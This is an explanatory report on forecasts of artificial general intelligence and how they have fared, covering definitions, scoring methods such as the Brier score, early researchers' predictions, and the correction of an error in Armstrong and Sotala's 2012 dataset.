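# Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Track Record

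## What is being forecast, and how can a forecast be scored?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most or all intellectual work at or above human level. Researchers, company heads, economists and professional forecasters have predicted its arrival since the 1950s. People in the field call these predictions timelines. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that decision-makers already rely on timelines although the methods behind them are still immature.

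Forecasters arrive at their dates in several ways. The simplest is individual judgement, in which someone who knows the field names a year. Survey organisers ask hundreds or thousands of researchers the same question and combine the answers. In forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, participants earn points or money for being right. Some modellers estimate how much computation human-level intelligence needs and when a developer could afford it. Others measure some property of AI systems over several years and extrapolate the trend. Scenario writers set out one possible course of events step by step, which exposes gaps in the story but does not by itself yield a probability.

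One forecast made by extrapolation clearly succeeded. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and projected that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, as one did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most other AI forecasts did worse because their targets were much vaguer. Chess players accept ratings as a measure of strength, but general intelligence has no comparable measure, so whether a forecast of it came true depends on what the forecaster meant by the term.

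### The targets

AGI has several definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), reports forecasts from a panel that was given more specific criteria. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. A system could meet either of the last two definitions without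 being able to do physical work.

Surveys of researchers mostly use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but define it differently. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify what "most" meant. Zhang and colleagues (2022), reporting a 2019 survey in a paper also called *Forecasting AI Progress*, used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to do better than the median worker in each of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The strictest definition, which this report uses from here on, comes from the surveys of the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of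 AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition many years before they meet this one.

The AI Impacts surveys have a companion target, full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both targets the organisers told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Read literally, the two should fall close together, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Respondents put the even-odds dates about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that some people were thinking about adoption in spite of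 the instruction. The mistake is easy to make: Sarma and colleagues themselves describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording rules out. (Language models drafted most of the RAND review, with human researchers checking it, and its definitions are worth comparing with the originals.)

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world. According to Sarma and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings a change at least as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, and later forecasters often interpret this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Such effects may come years after the capability that causes them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. When American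 factories electrified, productivity gains came two to four decades after initial adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must repeat that delay, but a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

At the other extreme stands a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, which its readers first met as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and which now asks about "weakly general AI". A single system must pass four tests:

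- hold a conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots that judges mistake for people;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten such exams in training;
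- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or talk about the game while playing it. A typical college-educated person could easily meet all four criteria, but a machine could meet them without being able to do anyone's job. A machine that did a lawyer's whole job would still fail if it could not learn the Atari game. Metaculus also has a harder question on "general AI". According to the copy on Longterm Wiki, that question requires a system to have general robotic abilities and to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected a system to meet the weak version in October 2027 and the harder one in June 2033.

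### Dates and probabilities

A useful timeline spreads probability over many years. Suppose a forecaster, Marta, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2085. Her median date is 2040, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never. She puts 40% on the twelve years from 2028 to 2040 and another 40% on the next forty-five. Many timelines are lopsided like this because AGI cannot arrive in the past and might take a very long time.

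Suppose Marta's curve gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A newspaper might report that she "predicts AGI by 2030", when she thinks there is an 80% chance it won't arrive by then. If it doesn't, someone who flatly said "AGI by 2030" was wrong, while Marta has seen the outcome she considered more likely. She may still want to prepare for AGI by 2030, since a 20% chance of such a major event is high enough to justify preparing. Vaguer statements are harder to score. Shah and colleagues call themselves highly uncertain and find it "plausible" that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. One reader could take that to mean 10% and another 50%, and no outcome in 2030 would prove either of them wrong.

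Timelines can also move later even if the forecaster made no mistake. If 2028 ends without AGI, Marta has to remove the 10% she had placed on AGI arriving by then and rescale the remaining 90% to 100%. Her probability of AGI by 2040 drops from 50% to 44% (40 divided by 90), and her median moves a few years past 2040, although all she has learned is that AGI did not come early.

Real forecasts have the same structure. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2027, with 25% of the probability before January 2026 and 25% after June 2030, including 2.3% after 2200. Forecasters thus gave a 75% chance that no such system would arrive before January 2026, so if none did, that would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

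Some published medians come with a condition attached. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050 as the even-odds year for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, but only on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. The median expert thought that 80% likely. For a single person holding both views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the unconditional median falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (Medians of a group do not multiply exactly, so this is a rough figure.)

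Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. They gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The even-odds date for HLMI was 17 years away among people who supplied years and 34 years away among those who supplied probabilities, though in principle both forms draw out the same beliefs. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

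### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Forecasters call this resolution, and it works best with criteria written beforehand. Metaculus accepts either a demonstration that a system passes the four tests or a credible statement by its developers that it could. If people dispute the case, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The Forecasting Research Institute asks respondents to forecast when more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists.

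Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. A single forecast can't show whether someone is calibrated, and calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a tournament where 30% of the events happen, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those answers don't help distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

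The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. For each question, take the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap. Then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here are Marta and a bolder forecaster, Karl, on three invented questions.

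| Question | Outcome | Marta | Squared gap | Karl | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a named AI model pass a set exam this year? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Will a named company release a new chip this year? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Will any model exceed 90% on a named test this year? | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.097 | | 0.27 |

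Karl was certain and correct twice, while Marta never went above 80%, but his one confident mistake makes his score much worse than hers. It is also slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% to every question.

Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If Marta believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She cannot change the second term, which reflects her uncertainty about the event, but she can make the first term zero by reporting *q*.

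### Why the record is one-sided

A prediction of AGI by 2000 has already failed, but nobody can show that a prediction of 2060 is too late until AGI arrives. Suppose that in 1970 twenty people had predicted AGI for 1990 and twenty for 2060, and that it arrives in 2035. A historian writing in 2026 would find twenty failed predictions, all too early, and twenty that were still open. A historian writing in 2036 would find twenty that were 45 years too early and twenty that were 25 years too late. Any list of failed predictions made before AGI arrives therefore contains only ones that were too early, whether forecasters tend to predict AGI too early or too late. The list is still evidence against the people on it who were confident in their predictions.

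*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks eleven predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 the site's keepers had settled five of them, counting one hit and four misses, and published a success rate of 20%. In all four misses, the forecaster expected something to come sooner than it did. The rate excludes the six open predictions, three of which the keepers consider on track. The keepers also choose the "loudest" predictions, which favours bold ones. Narrower milestones, such as a benchmark score, give a fairer test because they can arrive ahead of schedule and show that a forecaster was too cautious.

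Sarma and colleagues go further on AGI itself, arguing that no AGI forecast has been resolved in a way that tests calibration. AGI is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote, and they say most older predictions were informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. Their claim goes slightly too far if it means that nothing can be scored, since a person who gave AGI a 90% chance by 2000 has a Brier score of 0.81 on that question. But further misses for 2010 and 2020 would add little, because all three forecasts depend on the date of one event, and testing calibration requires many separate events. Low-probability forecasts are even less informative when the event doesn't happen. The respondents surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, so if it has not arrived by the end of that year, that will be the outcome they thought likely.

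One could instead judge forecasters by the questions that do resolve. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). That is a large difference in skill, but Mellers and colleagues measured it over less than a year.

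Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at short-range forecasting must carry over to long-range questions. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by a named year, but badly calibrated on when machines will reach human-level general intelligence, because that target is vague and feedback may take decades. Short-range skill may still help at long range, but nobody has been able to check. It is also unclear how much weight to give superforecasters' expertise in forecasting relative to AI researchers' expertise in AI. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of structured argument. At least one group's estimates must be badly wrong, but past scores are not enough to tell which.

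## What did the first AI researchers predict?

People who distrust new AI timelines often point out that the field's founders expected human-level machines well before the end of the twentieth century. Luke Muehlhauser, then an analyst for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of these forecasts to their original publications. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the best-known quotations exaggerate it.

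### Turing, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person converses by teleprinter with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. He expected that by about 2000 a computer would deceive the average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports the 30% figure but two pages later shortens the forecast to "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000", which is a much bolder claim. No program could dependably deceive 30% of questioners in 2000. Modern chatbots have exceeded that rate in short typed conversations, more than two decades after Turing's date.

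Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first reasoning programs with Allen Newell, gave much earlier dates. In a 1957 talk, which the economics blog Conversable Economist excerpts in *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".

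The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Russell and Norvig had projected that year from chess ratings, but Simon had no such trend to extend, only a few programs that could play at a basic level. No computer had produced the predicted theorem by 1967 either, and AI systems have begun to produce new mathematics regularly only in the 2020s. The music prediction is nearly impossible to score. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that "a competent judge" found the results aesthetically interesting, so on a generous reading the prediction had almost come true before he made it.

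Simon's most quoted forecast, which he made in 1960 and reprinted in 1965, was that machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He was discussing which jobs people would still hold in 1980. Applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, he reasoned that machines would take the tasks where their lead over people was greatest and people would keep those where it was smallest. He expected people to keep doing manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and providing face-to-face services.

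Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. That seems half right. Simon did not claim that machines would do every task more cheaply, as the definition of HLMI requires, and he clearly expected people to keep working. But comparative advantage can keep people working even when machines are better at everything, so the context does little to soften his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was false in 1980.

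Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He lived until 2016, but because he said "may", no outcome could prove him wrong. He was more definite in 1967, when he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Machines in 1997 could play superb chess but do very little else that people use their intellects for, so the 1967 forecast was wrong.

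John McCarthy helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but Muehlhauser found no dated forecast by McCarthy himself from those years. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that building one would take "five to 500 years" and some conceptual breakthroughs. He said the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first.

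### The *Life* magazine quotation

The most extreme forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, who may never have made it. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years (between 1973 and 1978) there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would reach genius level a few months after it began educating itself.

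Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw the article, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. The rest of the article gives reason to believe him. Darrach described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the project and spent much time with Darrach, said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything to him. Darrach also wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

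Minsky may still have said something like this. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky later recalled that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away, but the earliest record of him endorsing it dates from 1981. Still, the *Life* quotation fits badly with his published 1967 forecast, which allowed a generation. A list of failed forecasts should include the 1967 forecast and either leave out the *Life* quotation or mark it as disputed.

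### I. J. Good's moving date

The mathematician and cryptologist Irving John Good predicted a date for roughly the same event several times, so we can measure how fast his forecast slipped.

| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so between about 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
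| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" before 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

The reasoning behind the 1978 date was loose. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) observed that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but that only the last million or so involved humans. He concluded that the hard part was probably building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's intelligence only slightly more than that. Its makers could educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better machine. Good introduced the date with "for what it is worth" and admitted that machine intelligence might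 have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

In 1962 he predicted that the machine would arrive in 1978, 16 years away. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, 24 years away, so his forecast had slipped by two years for every year that passed. Measured from 1959, when his central guess was 1979, it slipped by about 1.4 years per year.

Some slippage is reasonable, as it was for Marta. Someone who gave the machine the same chance of arriving in every future year would postpone the median date by exactly one year per year. Good's date slipped twice as fast, so he had probably also come to think the problem was harder than it had looked in 1962. His 1965 forecast doesn't help measure the slip, because a better-than-even chance before 2000 is compatible with any median before then, including 1978 and 1994.

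All these dates have passed, including 2004, the end of his last range. His description of the machine has proved much more accurate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1964) thought it would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", carry out enormous numbers of operations in parallel, learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and need great skill with ordinary language. This broadly describes the leading AI systems of the 2020s, except that Good also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by miniature radio.

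### How many researchers shared the optimism?

Simon and Minsky were prominent but did not persuade everybody. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times faster than a 704.) He was more willing to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

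Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had helped to organise the Dartmouth conference, told the same panel that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different type of computer from any that then existed. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that expected machines alone would not do much thinking of military value before 1980. He planned for a period in which people and computers would work together, which he said might last 10 years or 500.

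The best evidence about the wider field is a poll from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. In percentages that Muehlhauser takes from a second paper of 1973, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

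Nearly three quarters of these researchers did not expect human-level AI by 1992. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) notes that the median answer of fifty years was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, although respondents who had thirty-five years in mind may have rounded up, because the poll seems to have offered only five options. In 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still have turned out right. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022 without human-level AI, so more than half of the answers have now proved too early. The poll is strong evidence against the claim that the whole field thought human-level AI was twenty years away, but it is compatible with the milder claim that most researchers in 1972 expected it too soon.

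The Michie poll can't show what its respondents would have said in 1960, before they had watched the early programs stall. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, little is known about how the poll worked, including whether Donald Michie ran it himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so a person who answered "20 years" may have been nearly certain or guessing.

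Michie wrote that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and could only collect opinions. The opinions that reached print were probably not typical. Most early AI publications gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than enthusiasts to write one down. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of a meeting that Michie and nine others held in June 1972, argues that the participants were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about AI's effects on society, and that they said this partly because their funding was under threat. Researchers' public statements in those years, whether cautious or enthusiastic, may therefore not reflect what they privately believed.

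### Why the optimists were wrong

Many early researchers thought that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a subject as any for discovering them. If so, a program that played great chess would be close to general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that this was false, because it beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else. Even if a computer had become world champion by 1967, as Simon predicted, human-level AI would not have followed soon afterwards.

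The early programs also made the remaining work look easier than it was. By 1957 computers were designing small electric motors to customers' specifications and playing a fair game of draughts. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the Dartmouth organisers had long experience of solving hard problems by breaking them into simple models and improving those until they worked, and that intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers already did complicated mathematics that had required highly skilled people, so nobody in 1955 had a strong reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder.

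Michie thought researchers misjudged such tasks because people are too good at them. An amateur chess player can see that a grandmaster's play is deep. But "every man is a Grandmaster" at finding his way around a room and handling objects, and has forgotten how he learned these skills. Michie compared the computer that guided Apollo to the moon with a machine that could walk to the tobacconist's and back. The flight was easier to program because a few equations described everything that mattered. On the way to the shop, the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the street wet, and no programmer could list every case in advance.

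Language posed the same difficulty. The computer scientist Terry Winograd devised a pair of sentences in which councillors refuse some women a permit for a demonstration. If they refuse "because they feared violence", "they" are the councillors. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" are the women. The grammar is identical, so only knowledge of politics can show who "they" are. The pair later led to the Winograd schemas in Metaculus's question about weakly general AI.

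Many programs worked by trying out possibilities, which multiply quickly as a program looks further ahead. Suppose a chess player has thirty legal moves in each position. A program that looks two moves ahead, one for each side, has to consider 900 positions. Four moves ahead there are 810,000, and ten moves ahead about 590 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Because of this growth, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion, a method that worked well on a small problem could be useless on a slightly bigger one. The Dartmouth organisers knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, but they underestimated how hard it would be to avoid.

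One way to avoid it was to give the program knowledge. Michie described DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound with 11,428,365 possible structures, DENDRAL used its stored chemical theory and a mass spectrum to narrow them to 22,366. A count of one type of chemical group left a single candidate. The result was impressive, but it depended on facts about chemistry that were useless for chess or conversation.

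### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made many of these criticisms in 1965, before most of the optimistic deadlines had passed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND, he described a recurring pattern in which a program had some early success, its makers promised much more, and then unexpected difficulties stopped them. He argued that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise objects and resolve ambiguous language, and that the programs of the day worked very differently. He predicted that the optimism would fade and that good chess programs were still far off.

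Armstrong and colleagues judge these criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, and Muehlhauser agrees. But they disagree about how far Dreyfus overreached. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, which would in the long run need "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues read this literally and count it as a failure, since digital computers now beat everyone at chess and translate most texts intelligibly. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was careless with language, and that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, in which people wrote explicit rules for handling symbols. On that narrower reading his claims hold up very well, because the systems that eventually coped with ambiguous language learn from examples, though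 they run on digital computers.

It is less clear that a sensible outsider should have believed Dreyfus in 1965. He had no background in computing, his tone was insulting, and he was contradicting people who had built working machines. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that by any reasonable standard the Dartmouth plan deserved more trust than Dreyfus's critique, but that the critique proved more accurate. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had been an analyst at the time and had read for fewer than 15 hours, mostly guided by enthusiasts, he might have shared their optimism, but that after more than 40 hours his views would probably have been close to those of Shannon and Pierce. He concedes that he can't be sure, because he read Dreyfus knowing how the next fifty years had turned out.

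### The AI winters and the expert-systems boom

Funders also lost patience. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the body that funded it in Britain, and the British government used his report to justify ending support at all but two universities. The American defence agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. Some historians date the first "AI winter", a period of scarce money and low expectations, from 1973. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, disagreed and called the decade from 1975 to 1985 a boom.

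By the early 1980s AI was attracting funding again, mainly for expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had about a hundred in use. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and American and British funders responded with programmes of their own.

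Few of the people involved were promising human-level AI. A 1982 *Fortune* article on whether researchers were close to genuine machine intelligence mostly described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Senior researchers who remembered the 1960s warned younger colleagues against repeating that decade's mistakes. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel discussion, near the height of the boom, at which Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to lower expectations before people were disappointed.

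Muehlhauser knows of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated from computing power and paid little attention to expert systems. When the market for expert systems shrank at the end of the 1980s, investors had good reason to complain that companies had oversold them, but hardly anyone had told investors that these systems would soon match a human mind.

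## Is human-level AI always predicted to be twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The forecasts I. J. Good made between 1959 and 1970 did stay roughly twenty years ahead, but testing the saying requires forecasts from many people over many decades.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to test whether human-level AI is always predicted to be twenty years away. It uses a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute, an American research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. The rest dealt with other matters, such as whether AI was possible at all.

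Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone named a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. He counted each survey as one prediction, using the median expert's date. Some people had predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI. He left their dates unchanged because the collection had about as many of each. Many statements needed a judgement call. For example, "within thirty years" could be a deadline thirty years away or a range whose midpoint is fifteen.

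About a third of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead (21 of 62 from experts and 13 of 33 from non-experts). One explanation is that a researcher who says "twenty years" can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Human-level AI is clearly not always predicted to be twenty years away, though, since nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range and experts' predictions were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster of expert predictions weak evidence.

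Armstrong and Sotala drew two stronger conclusions from comparing groups, neither of which has held up well. Experts and non-experts seemed to spread their predictions over the future in almost the same way, which suggested that expertise added nothing. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed also looked much like the whole collection, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

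### The spreadsheet error

Katja Grace, who worked on the same data at AI Impacts, discovered that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread column (*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, 2016). The public spreadsheet had eight columns for how each person had arrived at the prediction, but it did not classify people as experts or non-experts. One of the eight columns, "expert authority", had 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper.

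That label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. The AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were classed as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed *Life* quotation, was classed as an expert. Good, Hans Moravec and three others appeared in both groups because they made several predictions and explained only some of them. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, so the column was related to expertise, but not closely enough to support a conclusion about experts.

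Sotala accepted the correction in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. A misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant had led to a false conclusion in the paper. He added that Grace could catch the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Sotala still thought that experts were poor at predicting AI, for three reasons that the error did not affect. Experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists have found that people become good at a task when they get quick feedback, which AI forecasters almost never get. The disagreement is the most convincing reason, because if two experts give dates fifty years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. However, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that the combined spread of dates could still be informative even if most of the individual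 dates are far off.

Sarma and colleagues repeat the mistaken finding in their 2026 review for RAND. In their discussion of calibration, they report that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They cite a 2015 edition of the paper there, without mentioning the error that Grace had described ten years earlier. They are more careful about the cluster at 15 to 25 years, which they call "moving horizon" bias and describe as a finding from a limited dataset.

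### What the corrected data show

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains that AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection by removing duplicates, survey results, statements that were not about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Its researchers added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed and ended up with 65. They also changed the dating method, recording the first year in which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist. Under Armstrong's midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated fifty years apart, though people probably mean much the same by both. The new method has the opposite weakness, since it records someone who says that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 as predicting 3000.

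They then grouped people by what they worked on, separating researchers who aimed at general intelligence ("AGI researchers") from other AI researchers. Armstrong used the same four groups for a new comparison, which Grace published with her correction. The first two columns of figures are Armstrong's, and the medians come from AI Impacts.

| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
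|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did, and people outside these fields expected it much later. But the samples are tiny. The medians for futurists and for "others" rest on six people each, and the 13% in the fourth row is probably one person out of eight. The table also can't show which group was right. AGI researchers may know something that their colleagues don't, or they may have chosen their subject because they were optimistic about it.

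There is still weak evidence for the original cluster. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but this fifteen-year window should include more predictions than the ten-year window in the 2012 paper. AI Impacts also finds weak evidence that people tend to predict human-level AI in about twenty years, and little evidence that a bias causes this.

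### Do new predictions look like the failed ones?

Failed predictions resemble the whole collection of predictions, but that doesn't imply that forecasters keep making the same mistake. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why with a hypothetical case, adapted here. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, AI has not arrived.

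| Year of prediction | "Ten years" | "Twenty years" | "Thirty years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Open |
| 2000 | Failed | Open | Open |

The forecasters in this example behaved the same way each time. Yet half of the six failed predictions are for ten years, compared with a third of all nine, because short predictions fail first. So if forecasters never change, failed predictions should tend to be shorter than predictions overall. If the two sets look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, recent forecasters must have made fewer long predictions than earlier ones did. But with only 15 failed predictions, the resemblance may be partly luck.

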